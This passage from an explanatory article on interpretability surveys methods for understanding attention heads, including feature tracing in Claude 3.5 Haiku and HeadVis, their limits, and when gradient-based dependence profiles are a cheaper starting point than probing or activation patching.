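Here αᵢ is the strength of feature i at the reading position, βⱼ is the strength of feature j at the earlier position, uᵢ and uⱼ are the features' directions, and M combines the head's query and key matrices. The remaining terms come from biases and the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

Claude 3.5 Haiku answered yes when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and no when "yellow" was changed to "red". In both cases, the features that led to the answer received strong input from the "banana" token, so knowing that the token mattered would not explain why the answers differed.

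One group of heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour fitted it, and another group did so when the colour didn't fit. To test this, Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the queries of these heads, while leaving the question unchanged. Attention to "banana" shifted from the first group to the second, and the answer changed from yes to no.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of tracing on an early head in the same model. The head has several functions. It attends from a line break to the previous one, which helps the model keep track of line length. It also attends from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, which the tokenizer splits in two.

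For four-digit years, the tracing showed that a feature for the token "1" matched features for the three-digit endings. This suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tested different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature interactions had shown this cut-off.

They acknowledge that tracing individual examples doesn't yield a rule for other inputs. They also examined one pair of positions at a time, so they would miss any behaviour that depends on competition between positions in the softmax. The early head was unusually easy to interpret, and they only partly understood two heads from the middle of the model. Kamath and colleagues report that parts of some computations are lost in the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

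*Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary research notes by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, identifies the biggest remaining question as why models attend where they do. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) proposes another way to split queries and keys into interpretable parts, but still describes a lack of tools for answering that question.

### Where dependence profiles remain useful

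The methods answer different questions, and a dependence profile is usually the cheapest place to start:

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence profile | Which tokens a vector responds to | What it took from them, how, and whether later layers use it |
| Probe | Whether a classifier can read a property from a vector | Whether the model uses that property |
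| Activation patching | Whether a vector affects later computation | Which part of the vector matters, and why |
| Feature tracing | Which features raise or lower an attention score | Competition between positions, and behaviour on other inputs |

A profile can rule out an explanation even when it can't confirm one. If an early layer represents "patrolling" as a whole word, its vector at "rolling" must depend on "pat". If no replacement for "pat" changes that vector, and no other word in the text could supply the same information, then the layer doesn't represent the whole word there. A zero gradient alone is not enough to show this. Profiles also show that the architecture alone doesn't cause dependence to decline with distance, since the untrained GPT-2 has no such decline.

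Profiles also reduce the work for slower methods. Patching every position of a 1,000-token text in each of 32 layers takes 32,000 runs. Estimating one layer's profile with eight random projections takes eight backward passes. If 20 tokens account for most of the sensitivity, patching can start with those positions, which takes 640 runs. Also patching a random sample of low-ranked positions helps catch tokens that matter despite having small gradients.
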